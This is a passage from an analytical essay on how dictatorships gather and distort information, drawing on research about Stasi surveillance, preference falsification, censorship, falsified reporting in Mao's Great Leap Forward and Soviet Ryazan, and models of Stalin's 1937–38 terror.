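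All this took an enormous amount of clerical work. The postal department alone had more than 2,000 staff and, by common estimates, opened about 90,000 letters a day. BStU's *About the Archives* lists 111 kilometres of surviving records, including 12 kilometres of file cards from about 5,700 indexes.

### Breaking people up without arresting them

The Stasi called its covert harassment Zersetzung, which means "decomposition". In its first decades, the Stasi had simply arrested people. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), an account by the Brandenburg state office for the legacy of the dictatorship, traces the change to the 1970s, when East Germany joined the United Nations and signed the Helsinki accords, which committed it to respect human rights, and Western embassies and press offices opened in East Berlin. The party still wanted to suppress its opponents, but less visibly.

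In his directive, Mielke told officers to discredit a person by mixing true, checkable, damaging facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to refute. They were also to arrange failures in the victim's career and social life until he lost confidence in himself. The head of the department or region had to approve each plan, and plans against groups or well-known people went to Mielke or his deputy.

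In Jena in November 1976, the Stasi arrested several members of an opposition circle and deliberately left another member, Siegfried Reiprich, free. Interrogators then told or hinted to the prisoners that Reiprich had testified against them. After the government expelled the prisoners to West Germany, some of them publicly discussed their suspicions of him, and the rumour did not completely end until the Stasi files opened.

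In 1983 Stasi officers targeted a pastor who was active in a peace group in the Pankow district of Berlin. They circulated doctored photographs suggesting that she was having an affair. When she complained to the police, the Stasi had them question her friends, relatives and strangers, which spread the story further. She tried to withdraw the complaint, but the police refused. Stasi staff also attended the group's public meetings in large numbers and steered the discussion, mainly to make the evenings dull so that people looking for an open debate would stop coming.

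The method depended on the victim not knowing who was responsible. For weeks, angry strangers visited the dissident Wolfgang Templin, believing he had answered their small advertisements. He collected the cards he had supposedly written and took the story to the West German magazine Der Spiegel, and the Stasi stopped. Other victims never found an explanation. One woman kept noticing that something in her tidy flat had changed, and it drove her out of her mind. In 2007 Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that about 5,000 people had suffered lasting harm, but nobody can count them precisely.

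These cases fit Greitens's finding that services with good informers kill less, since an officer needs to know a person well to wreck that person's marriage or friendships. They also show that statistics on killings and arrests can leave out a great deal of cruelty.

### What the informers did to everyone else

Lichter and colleagues tried to measure the informers' effect on society as a whole by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border. Although East Germany was highly centralized, each of the Stasi's regional offices decided for itself how to secure its territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. A simple comparison of heavily watched places with others could have been misleading, because the Stasi might have sent more informers to places that were already different. To exclude purely local reasons for having many informers, the researchers predicted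 each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its region. They then followed people, classifying them by where they had lived in 1989.

An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, or 14 more informers per 10,000 residents, lowered trust in strangers slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of people who intended to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points, and turnout was lower too. Monthly income fell by 84 euros, or about 5 percent, and people spent more time unemployed. The effects on political interest appeared immediately after reunification and the economic effects a few years later, as one would expect if distrust came first and then held people back economically.

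The results depend heavily on the border comparison, which covers only 14 regions. Across all counties, people in heavily watched places trusted strangers slightly more than people elsewhere did, perhaps because the Stasi sent more informers to places with a lively civic life. In the results' favour, informer density did not predict any differences between the same neighbouring counties in the 1920s and 1930s. Turnout was also already lower in 1990, two years before citizens could read their files, so people were not just reacting to what the files revealed.

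### What fear hides from the ruler

Distrust also hurts the ruler. People who suspect an informer is at the table choose their words carefully, so the informer has less to report. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they really think, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998).

Suppose 30 percent of the people secretly oppose a ruler, and fear makes nine in ten of them applaud him anyway. He sees 97 percent applauding. If opposition doubles to 60 percent, he still sees 94 percent. Without fear, the applause would drop from 70 percent to 40, and he would know he was in trouble. In Wintrobe's account, a dictator can't tell who is loyal, so he tends to overpay the people whose support he needs most.

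Frightened people also deceive one another. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating one's views in public because of social pressure. He argues that it makes revolutions hard for anyone to foresee. In his model, each person joins a protest once enough others have, and the number required varies from person to person.

In Kuran's example, one person in a group of ten will protest alone. Two more will join once 20 percent of the group is protesting, and the others have thresholds of 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person's protest brings the total to only 10 percent, so nobody follows. But if one of the two people at 20 percent becomes slightly angrier and his threshold falls to 10, he joins the first protester. That makes 20 percent, which brings in the third person, who brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.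 Opinion is almost identical in both cases, and a poll would hardly distinguish them.

In May 1989 East German officials announced that almost 99 percent of voters had approved the single list of candidates in local elections. That June the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 activists. At the end of August, Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, asked his commanders whether another uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out. A colonel assured him that it was not, because they were there to prevent one. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

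The Stasi knew the organized opposition extremely well. Two of its informers, Ibrahim Böhme and Wolfgang Schnur, helped found new opposition parties that autumn. But the Stasi couldn't find out how many ordinary people would march once others did, because those people didn't know either. Kuran cites a poll taken a few months after the Wall fell, in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and 5 percent said they had expected it.

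The revolutions of 1989 had causes besides hidden opinions. Hungary had opened its border to the West, and Mikhail Gorbachev was evidently not going to send Soviet tanks. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who has studied the internal reports of communist regimes, argues that their leaders knew much about discontent, partly from citizens' complaints. East Germany's leaders could also see that tens of thousands of people had applied to emigrate. On this view, they lacked a remedy more than they lacked information, although officials also softened their reports to superiors. Kuran's theory is also hard to test, because it mainly predicts that the timing of a revolution will surprise people.

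Public support for an autocrat can also be mostly real. In early 2015 Timothy Frye and colleagues gave Russians lists of politicians and asked only how many they supported. Some lists included Vladimir Putin and others did not, so the difference in the average answer revealed his support without anyone stating a view of him. It came to about 80 percent, less than 10 points below the figure from direct questions.

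### Controlling the news

Rulers also try to control what their subjects read and hear. The strictest regimes try to censor everything. Soviet censors had to approve nearly every printed text, and North Korea issues radios that receive only state stations.

East Germany's leaders could not do this, since West German television reached most of the country but not the area around Dresden. In *Opium for the Masses*, Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used surveys from the last months of the regime to compare East Germans who could watch it with those who could not. They found that the viewers were more satisfied with the regime, probably because entertainment made life more bearable.

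Total censorship also makes the dictator's dilemma worse, because the ruler can no longer learn about a corrupt governor from complaints in the newspaper. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that this loss matters less to a ruler with plenty of oil, who can get by with a badly run bureaucracy. They found that dictatorships with more oil did tend to have less free media. In Peter Lorentzen's model of China, the government lets journalists expose local officials, which keeps the officials more honest, but it tightens control when discontent is so widespread that the stories might set off a revolt.

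Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied Chinese censorship by downloading posts from nearly 1,400 social media sites before the censors reached them and later checking which had disappeared. The censors often left up harsh criticism of the government but tended to delete any post about an event that might bring people into the streets, even if the post praised the government. A dictator following Kuran's model would do roughly the same, since people who learn how many others are protesting may join them. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky later re-examined the data and found that many of the surviving criticisms were answers to official requests for comment, so censors may have tolerated unsolicited criticism less than the original study suggested.

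Censorship can work even when it is easy to get around, because in ordinary times people do not look for news they have never learned to value. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free software for reading blocked foreign websites. Almost half never used it, and few of the others looked for political news. Students read such news regularly only after the researchers had encouraged them for several months. Many then kept reading and became more critical of the government.

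### Spin dictators

Some autocrats permit elections and a few critical newspapers, and rely on persuading most people that they govern well. Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman call them "spin dictators" in their 2022 book of that name, and contrast them with "fear dictators," who terrorize people openly. A spin dictator is more likely to ruin a critic with a libel suit or a tax case than to have him shot. They treat Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore as the model spin dictator.

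In the 1990s, Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru had to pay for the cooperation of television owners, politicians and judges. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept records of the bribes, which the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido compared. The typical bribe to the owner of a television channel was about a hundred times as large as the bribe to a politician, and judges received slightly less than politicians. Montesinos evidently considered television the most dangerous check on the government. In September 2000, a small cable channel he had not bribed broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and Fujimori's government fell within weeks.

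Guriev and Treisman report that 27 percent of non-democratic governments were carrying out mass killings in 1982, compared with 6 percent in 2012. They count a ruler as a spin dictator only if he allowed some opposition parties and critical media and his state committed fewer than ten political killings a year. Spin dictators made up 13 percent of the rulers who took power in the 1970s and 53 percent of those who did so in the 2000s, while the share of fear dictators fell from 60 percent to under 10. Guriev and Treisman attribute the change to more educated populations and closer ties with the outside world, which make open terror more damaging to a ruler. The end of the Cold War probably contributed too, since many of the earlier killings took place in civil wars that the superpowers helped fund.

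Later events have made the trend look less secure. Lukashenko's mass arrests in Belarus went against it, and Myanmar's army has killed thousands of civilians since its coup in 2021. Putin had been a leading example of a spin dictator. After he invaded Ukraine in 2022, his government closed the remaining independent broadcasters and threatened people who spread "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison. Guriev and Treisman agree that he now rules by fear. He could change methods within weeks because he had kept control of the police and the courts throughout his milder years.

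## Why did officials deceive the rulers they feared?

Rulers learned about their enemies from informers and opened letters. For nearly everything else, from harvests to provincial populations, they relied on reports from their own officials. An official knew that his superiors would judge him by these reports. They might promote him for good news and dismiss or execute him for bad news, even if drought was to blame. Neighbouring officials had the same incentive to exaggerate, and when they did, an honest man could look like the worst administrator in the region.

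Small lies can produce a large error because they compound. Suppose a village harvests 100 tons of grain, and the officials of the village, county, prefecture and province each add 10 percent. The village reports 110 tons, the county 121, the prefecture 133 and the province 146. If the government takes 30 percent of the province's figure, it collects 44 tons instead of 30 and leaves the villagers 56 instead of 70.

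A ruler who knows that each official adds 10 percent can divide the reported figure by 1.46 to get the true one. But suppose the next harvest is only 80 tons, and the officials, now more frightened, add 16 percent each. The report comes to 145 tons, almost the same as before. The ruler makes his usual correction and concludes that the village grew 99 tons, when the harvest has fallen by a fifth. To avoid the mistake, he would have to know how much more his officials lie in a bad year.

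Officials also understated harvests when that benefited them more. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes village leaders in 1950s China who hid part of the crop so that the state would take less of it. The practice was common enough for newspapers to include it in a list of "ten evils". Within a year or so, officials across China were overstating harvests instead.

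### The Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign, begun in 1958, to industrialize China very quickly. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao first silenced the doubters. Senior colleagues such as Zhou Enlai had resisted his plans for rapid growth, and in early 1958 Mao attacked them at a series of party conferences until they confessed their mistakes. Cautious provincial leaders, including Pan Fusheng of Henan, lost their posts, while Mao promoted Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for his plans, to the Politburo.

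Officials also knew roughly what figures their superiors hoped to see. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) reports that the central government gave most counties a grain-yield target based on their location, and that all the targets seem to have been unrealistically high.

On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tons per hectare. Officials elsewhere competed to beat it and called their records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tons of rice per hectare. A good farm today produces about 10 tons of rice per hectare. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated that year's grain harvest, including Jilin by 13 percent, Sichuan by 100 percent and Shandong by 308 percent.

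China's leaders did not fully believe the reported harvest figures. In November Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, reduced them to allow for exaggeration. He estimated the harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million, but the true figure was about 200 million. In theory, a superior who understands why his subordinates flatter him can correct for it and be right on average. Fan and colleagues suspect that Mao's wishful thinking kept him from correcting enough.

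The government then planned for a surplus that did not exist. Mao proposed sowing less grain, and the area planted fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. About 41 million farm workers had already left the fields, many to make iron and steel. Grain output dropped by 15 percent in 1959, yet the state took at least 10 percent more than the year before, and net grain exports rose to a record 4.2 million tons.

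In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticizing the campaign and the false reports. Mao purged him. The letter had not mentioned famine, but the purge made local officials even more afraid to admit that their harvests had failed. The central government told the few who did report shortages that year to find their own solutions. Some months later, these officials replied that the problem was under control, although it had become worse.

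In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders hid the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao received word of it only in late October 1960. He sent colleagues to investigate and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the party, spent two months in his native Hunan in early 1961 and found how false the reported figures were. The government took less grain and raised imports from 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961.

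Estimates of the death toll vary widely because the records are poor and scholars disagree about how many people would have died in normal years. Meng and colleagues cite 16.5 million from Ansley Coale, 30 million from Judith Banister and 45 million from Frank Dikötter. Wikipedia's *Great Leap Forward* gives a range of 15 to 55 million.

### Who knew, and what the grain quotas did

To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues examined what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province. Provincial officials decided how much of the remaining state grain to sell back to hungry villages, and could do so without telling Beijing. By 1959 the provinces with the worst famine were already selling more grain back to their villages, but Beijing did not move less grain out of those provinces until 1961. This suggests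 that provincial officials knew about the famine while the central government did not.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. A government that knew about the deaths and accepted them would also have kept taking grain, so this test cannot show how far error explains deaths under dictators. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were the party's base of support, that Mao knew famines had brought down dynasties, and that he changed course in 1961. Even if Mao did not know about the deaths, he was responsible for his ignorance, since he had punished the people who might have corrected it.

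False reports may not have been the only problem. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside as a whole still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times what they estimate people needed to stay alive. So the famine must have depended on where the food was. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person.

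One explanation is the way the state set its quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance, using past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so a quota might depend on a crop from two or more years earlier.

In the paper's worked example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food a year. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests fall by 20 percent. The government wants everyone to eat equally well on average, so each year it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B and sends the grain to the city. In a bad year, A grows 200 tons and keeps 94, while B grows 136 and keeps 107. People in A, the region with the better farmland, starve even though the country has grown 336 tons and needs only 300.

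Meng and colleagues estimate that this rule accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. The rule had a sensible purpose. It kept a region's quota independent of that year's report so that nobody would gain by lying in it. But it also meant that honestly reporting a failed harvest did not help the village that year.

Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was so rigid. When floods ruined crops in 1954, the state cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent grain into the province. They find that provinces with falling harvests generally gave up less grain in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that the relief in 1954 did not match the losses. Both explanations are probably partly right. The state adjusted quotas slowly in every year, and in 1959 the reports it could have used to correct them were false. Officials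 could also report a flood more easily than a failure of Mao's own policy.

Beijing could not rely on its statisticians for accurate figures either. Local governments controlled the local statistical bureaus, and Xue Muqiao, the head of the national bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them.

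### The Ryazan meat campaign

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted to overtake the United States in meat production. At the end of 1958 the party in Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, promised to deliver 75,000 tons of meat the next year, up from about 48,000. A few days later an official arrived from Moscow and asked for 150,000. Aleksei Larionov, the regional party leader, agreed, and in December 1959 he announced that Ryazan had met the target.

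The real figure was about 60,000 tons. Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, uses the party's own investigation to account for the rest. Ryazan's agents bought 39,500 tons elsewhere, some of it from ordinary shops in Moscow. Officials also counted 31,200 tons of cattle supposedly still being fattened on farms, but they had counted some animals twice and invented others. Another 16,800 tons existed only on paper, because shops sold meat back to the farms, which delivered it to the state again. With the real meat, the total comes to 147,500 tons.

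Larionov terrorized his subordinates, who joked that he would hang them from hooks in his office ceiling if they missed the target. But fear alone could not have produced the fraud, because hundreds of people had to forge receipts and trust one another not to talk. Larionov had worked with his main district leaders for years, protected them and rarely dismissed any.

Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region with a bullying leader and an absurd meat target. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, dismissed people constantly, and in 1954 and 1955 he replaced 40 first secretaries in a region of 42 districts. His officials cheated far less than Ryazan's, apparently because they did not know one another well enough to risk it, and they reported the cheating that did occur. A comparison of two regions cannot prove much, but it suggests that a ruler can make collusion harder by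 moving officials around. The drawback is that officials do not stay long enough to learn their jobs.

Larionov killed himself in September 1960, just before his dismissal. Investigations in other regions led to the largest purge of regional party leaders since Stalin's death. When Khrushchev's colleagues overthrew him in 1964, they held the Ryazan affair against him.

### Getting round the officials

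Rulers have long known that their officials deceive them. The Qing emperors of China received most reports through a bureaucracy whose clerks could delay or alter them. In the late seventeenth century the Kangxi emperor began to let trusted officials write to him privately, and his son, the Yongzheng emperor, let more than a thousand people do so. They sent these secret palace memorials in locked boxes, and the emperor wrote his replies on the same sheets. A governor could not be sure which of his subordinates was writing to the emperor about him.

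The China Project's *What an 18th-century sorcery scare tells us about imperial China* notes that these memorials are among the sources for *Soulstealers* (1990), the historian Philip Kuhn's account of a sorcery scare in 1768. That spring, people south of the Yangzi heard that sorcerers were cutting off the ends of men's braids to steal their souls. Most governors paid little attention at first, according to Kladensky's review of the book. But the Qianlong emperor suspected a rebellion, because his Manchu dynasty made Chinese men wear the braid as a sign of submission.

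The governor of Shandong, Funihan, wrote to the emperor that beggars he had arrested had confessed and named master sorcerers in the south. The emperor demanded to know why the southern governors had found nobody. He kept writing to them, and they began to find suspects too. History News Network describes how officials who wanted to prove their loyalty tortured people until they confessed. Each confession seemed to confirm that the plot was real.

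That autumn the emperor's closest advisers questioned the main prisoners again, and their stories proved unreliable. Funihan had falsely assured the emperor that he had not used torture. The emperor called off the hunt without having found a real sorcerer. He demoted Funihan, but he also punished southern officials for failing to report the rumours, so his officials had little reason to be more sceptical next time. The secret letters bypassed the clerks who stood between the emperor and his governors, but the governors still wanted to please him, so they told him what he wanted to hear.

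Inspectors and petitions had a different weakness, because local leaders could often interfere with them. During the Great Leap, officials staged scenes of plenty for visitors from Beijing. In Ryazan, Larionov had a statistical inspector fired for finding irregularities in one district. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for the state procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev that he could find plenty of paperwork but no meat. The district leader called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate, and more than 60 local dignitaries signed a statement that he was lying. He backed down. Moscow believed a similar denial from another district, and a senior party official later defended that decision by asking, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?"

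A rival agency can report what ordinary officials hide, provided those officials do not control it. The KGB in Ryazan received anonymous letters about the fraud, but its local head asked Larionov for permission to investigate, and Larionov refused. In Kirov, by contrast, people sent 5,281 complaints to the party's Central Committee in 1960, and these helped bring down Pcheliakov. Gorlizki's evidence also suggests that Moscow could check a region without much difficulty once it wanted to, since its commission needed only a few months to discredit Ryazan's figures.

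### Checking growth from space

Satellites can now measure some things without relying on officials. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared officially reported economic growth with the night-time light that satellites recorded in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Richer places generally give off more light, which a statistics office cannot easily fake.

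He found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent becomes 2.7 percent in the official figures. A country that did this every year from 1992 to 2013 would report total growth of 75 percent when its economy had grown by 52 percent.

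The estimate assumes that, without manipulation, the link between light and output would be the same in autocracies and democracies, which might not be true. An autocrat may build floodlit monuments, or a country may grow through farming and mining, which produce little light. Martinez accounted for many such differences, including economic structure and access to electricity, and the gap remained. Other economists have pointed out that the satellites were not designed to measure economies. The satellites' readings are poor for small and rural places, and the relationship between light and output changes with the size of the area and the period studied.

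The timing of the gap is better evidence of lying. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), an earlier version of the study, found that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became too rich to qualify for foreign aid. A government that wants aid has a reason to look poor, as did the Chinese villages that hid their grain. There is no obvious reason why the physical relationship between light and output would change at the same times. Still, the 35 percent figure is an average with considerable uncertainty, and it doesn't prove that any particular country lied.

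It also leaves open whether local officials are fooling the ruler or the ruler knows the truth and is fooling everyone else. Martinez told the US broadcaster VOA (2022) that the press and the opposition scrutinize official numbers in democracies, while autocracies largely lack such checks. Their absence would allow either kind of lie.

### What better measurement could not cure

Better measurement would have helped with several of these problems. China's government needed more than a year to check a harvest, and it could not see prices rise as food ran short because it had closed the private grain markets. A satellite picture of the fields in the summer of 1959 could have revealed the failure before the state collected its grain. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and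 bank loans because the official growth figures were unreliable. But even these figures are useful only while nobody's promotion depends on them, since officials judged on rail traffic would have a reason to run empty trains.

Some facts also cannot be measured by any instrument. Counting crops or lights would not have shown Qianlong whether his subjects were loyal, so he would still have faced the dictator's dilemma.

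Accurate figures also cannot help a ruler who punishes people for producing them. In the Soviet census of January 1937, statisticians counted about 162 million people, at least eight million fewer than the leadership expected. Millions had died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. Stalin's government suppressed the results and, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's study, executed the officials in charge. The country held another census in January 1939, and that March, before the statisticians had finished processing it, Stalin announced that the population was 170 million.

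## What drove the worst mass killings?

Stalin's government executed census officials who had displeased him, but in 1937 and 1938 his police also shot hundreds of thousands of ordinary people he had never met. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, estimates that organized campaigns against civilians have killed 80 to 200 million people since 1900, compared with 34 million soldiers who died in twentieth-century battles.

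There are four main explanations for why rulers commit mass killings, and they predict different things. If a ruler kills because he fears being overthrown, the killing should increase when he feels threatened, target people who might plausibly threaten him, and stop when he feels safe. If he kills for an ideology, the killing should target the people his doctrine condemns, however weak they are, and continue even when it harms his own interests. Nazi Germany kept deporting Jews to death camps while it was losing the war and short of workers.

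If the cause is the ruler's own cruelty, we should expect the killing to start and end with his rule and to go beyond anything he needs. Finally, he may not intend the deaths at all. Deaths caused by error should fall once he learns the truth, but not those caused by indifference, because he already knows about them and does not care enough to act.

### The terror of 1937 and 1938

Most of the people killed in Stalin's terror were ordinary people, though the best-known victims were senior communists. Of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress, the police arrested 1,108 and executed 848. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) uses the archives of the NKVD, the secret police, to study how the government selected its ordinary victims.

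On 3 July 1937 Stalin sent a telegram to regional party secretaries about "returning kulaks and criminals". Kulaks were richer peasants, whom the state had dispossessed and often deported a few years earlier. He wanted the most hostile to be shot, and he gave the regions five days to report how many people they proposed to shoot and how many to deport. Over the next few weeks he met Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, fifteen times. On 30 July Yezhov issued Order 00447, which covered former kulaks, criminals and "other anti-Soviet elements".

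The order divided these people into two categories. The police were to shoot those in the first and imprison those in the second. Yezhov set a quota, which he called a limit, for each category in each of 65 regions. He counted the Gulag, the system of labour camps, as one of the regions and gave it a quota only for executions, since its inmates were already prisoners. In each region, a board of three men called a troika passed the sentences. It usually consisted of the local police chief, party secretary and prosecutor. The troikas approved what the investigators recommended, without holding trials.

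Yezhov invited the regions to ask for higher quotas, and many did. The NKVD chief in Western Siberia had already proposed 10,924 people for the first category, those to be shot, and Yezhov's order set his quota at 5,000. Across the country, the operation grew beyond the original plan.

| | Executions | Prison or camp |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas in the order of 30 July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 |
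| Increases approved only within the NKVD | 129,655 | 170,960 |
| Total approved | 356,105 | 397,210 |
| Sentences recorded | 386,798 | 380,599 |

The police shot about 387,000 people, roughly five times as many as the order had first allowed, and Stalin must have known. The Politburo, the party's top committee, had stopped holding formal meetings and did what he wanted. Four-fifths of the quota increases it approved were for executions. The original quotas and these increases together authorized about 226,000 of the killings. It is less clear who authorized the rest. Yezhov later told his interrogators that he had kept Stalin informed, but his deputy told them that Yezhov had deceived the party. Gregory and colleagues point out that Stalin ended the whole operation with one decree in November 1938, which suggests that he had remained in control. They do not rule out that some regions went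 further than he intended.

Local officials asked for more victims in 1937. Soviet factory managers generally lobbied for lower targets, which were easier to meet, but a police chief had reason to ask for a higher one, because a low figure might look like sympathy for enemies at a time when the NKVD was arresting its own officers. Stalin could have refused these requests. In 1930, during the deportation of the kulaks, the Urals and other regions had asked for higher quotas, and the party's Central Committee had told them to keep to the original ones.

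The NKVD also ran operations, without quotas, against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other nationalities whom Stalin suspected of spying for foreign governments. In these operations it shot about 247,000 people and imprisoned 97,000, so it shot 72 percent of those it sentenced, compared with half under Order 00447. By November 1938 the NKVD had shot about 687,000 people in all.

### Killing people who might be enemies

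Gregory and his co-authors start from the observation that a dictator can change the population to suit his policies by removing people who oppose them, whereas a democratic politician adjusts his policies to suit the voters. In their model, some people are enemies who would join a revolt, and everyone else is harmless. A revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population. The more secure the dictator, the larger the share he can tolerate.

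The dictator knows how many enemies he has but not who they are. His police label each person as an enemy or as harmless, and they are right more often than not. Suppose enemies make up a share α of the population and a share s of the people the police label as enemies. If the dictator can tolerate a share θ of enemies among the survivors, he has to kill a share (α − θ) / (s − θ) of the population.

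Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are enemies of the ruler, and he is safe if enemies make up no more than 8 percent of the survivors. If the police never make mistakes, he has to kill 22 people, all of them enemies. If the police are right 90 percent of the time, they list 90 of the enemies and also 90 of the 900 harmless people. Half the people on the list are harmless, and he has to kill 48 people from it. If the police are right only 70 percent of the time, the list grows to 340 people, of whom 70 are enemies. He then has to kill 159 people, which is more than the total number of enemies in the town, and about 126 of those killed are harmless.

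The number of people a ruler has reason to kill also depends on how secure the ruler is. If police identify enemies correctly 90 percent of the time, a ruler who can tolerate enemies making up only 5 percent of the population has to kill 111 people, while one who can tolerate 10 percent has no reason to kill anyone.

*Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), the published version of the paper, stresses that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill people who are not his enemies. He can't identify his enemies individually, so he chooses victims by category, such as former kulaks or former members of banned parties, and accepts that most of them would never have acted against him.

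### How well the model fits

Some of the record fits very well. In the 1930 campaign against kulaks, the targets were fairly easy to recognize because a kulak had land, livestock and perhaps hired workers. Party leaders worried about mistakes and complained when local officials seized the property of poorer peasants. The police checked tax records when people appealed. About a third of the people the police arrested that year went to prison or were shot.

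In 1937 Stalin thought that his enemies were hiding among workers, collective farmers and party members, where nobody could identify them. He said the purge of the party would achieve its goal even if only 5 percent of the people killed were really enemies. About 85 percent of those arrested that year were imprisoned or shot. When officers asked about arresting people in their seventies and eighties, Yezhov answered, "If they can stand, shoot them." Relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters of protest a month, with little effect.

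Stalin also had reasons to think he had more enemies than before. Many of the peasants he had deported in 1930 were coming home, legally or illegally, and they had good reason to hate him. The 1936 constitution had given the vote back to former priests, traders and others whom the regime had excluded. In the 1937 census, more than half the population said they believed in God, despite years of official campaigns against religion. War with Germany or Japan was becoming more likely, and Stalin feared that people at home would help the invaders.

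Other parts of the record are harder for the model to explain. The economists themselves say Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, because he had since taken control of the Politburo and the police. Under the model, greater security should have meant fewer killings, so it can explain the terror only if the number of enemies had risen sharply or Stalin's information had become much worse. The number of enemies is hard to check, because an enemy was anyone Stalin considered one. If the killing itself is the main evidence that he saw more enemies, the explanation is close to circular. The economists also have only three campaigns to compare, all under one ruler, and they say this is enough to show consistency with the model but not to test it statistically.

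The conviction rates match the model only in direction. The version that covers arrests assumes that the police arrest people at random, that enemies are a minority, and that the police judge correctly more often than not. Under those assumptions, the police would always convict fewer than half of the people they arrest, far below 85 percent.

A bigger problem is how little the terror could have reduced the share of enemies in the population. Order 00447 and the national operations removed about 1.1 million people, or roughly 1 percent of Soviet adults. Suppose 4 percent of adults were enemies and, as Stalin expected, only 5 percent of the victims were. Removing the victims would have reduced the enemies' share from 4 percent to 3.99 percent. Even if every victim had been an enemy, it would have fallen only to about 3 percent. If there had been fewer enemies to begin with, the same killing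 could have removed a larger proportion of them, but they would also have been less able to start a revolution.

So if the terror made Stalin safer, it probably did so mainly by frightening the survivors, an effect the model leaves out. Yezhov ordered the police to carry out the sentences in complete secrecy, which is odd if the purpose was to frighten people. But people could still see their neighbours disappear. The model also leaves out the enemies that killing creates. In Guatemala in the 1970s and 1980s, the army massacred Maya villagers to defeat a guerrilla movement, and many Maya joined the guerrillas as a result.

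### Ideology, fear and cruelty

A ruler's beliefs help to determine whom he fears. Leader Maynard argues that the people behind mass killings usually think they are defending their country or government, and that they use the ordinary language of war and policing. Their ideology leads them to believe that certain civilians are dangerous, guilty of serious crimes and not really part of the nation, and that there is no alternative to killing them. He holds that leaders with different beliefs would generally choose something less extreme in the same position. He therefore criticizes scholars who treat ideology and security as competing motives.

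Ideology explains the choice of kulaks better than fear alone does. A peasant who had once owned two cows and hired a labourer seemed threatening mainly to someone who believed in class war. The national operations are less clearly ideological, because nothing in Marxism condemns Poles or Latvians. Stalin distrusted them because they had ties to countries he might soon have to fight. His officers did not always apply that test. In the Perm region, the NKVD arrested 4,142 people in the operation against Germans, of whom only 390 were German.

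Some historians put more weight on Stalin himself. Baberowski's *Scorched Earth* (2012) opens with the novelist Martin Amis's line that "Stalin did it because Stalin liked it." Stalin's treatment of his close colleagues is evidence for this view. He had several of their wives arrested, including those of his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov and his own secretary, and the husbands went on working for him. Gregory and his co-authors interpret this as a test of loyalty, since a man who would serve Stalin after that would probably do anything. Stalin may have ordered the arrests both to test loyalty and because he liked doing it.

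But cruelty does not explain the timing. Stalin was presumably much the same man in 1937 as in 1930, when the police executed about 18,000 people in the first months of the campaign against the kulaks. Cruelty also explains little about why people carried out the killings. Leader Maynard reports that secret police and armies often try to keep sadists out, and that only a small minority of killers seem to have acted reluctantly under threat of death. A ruler's cruelty probably matters most because it removes a restraint. A less cruel ruler with the same fears might have deported or jailed people instead.

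### Counting the greatest atrocities

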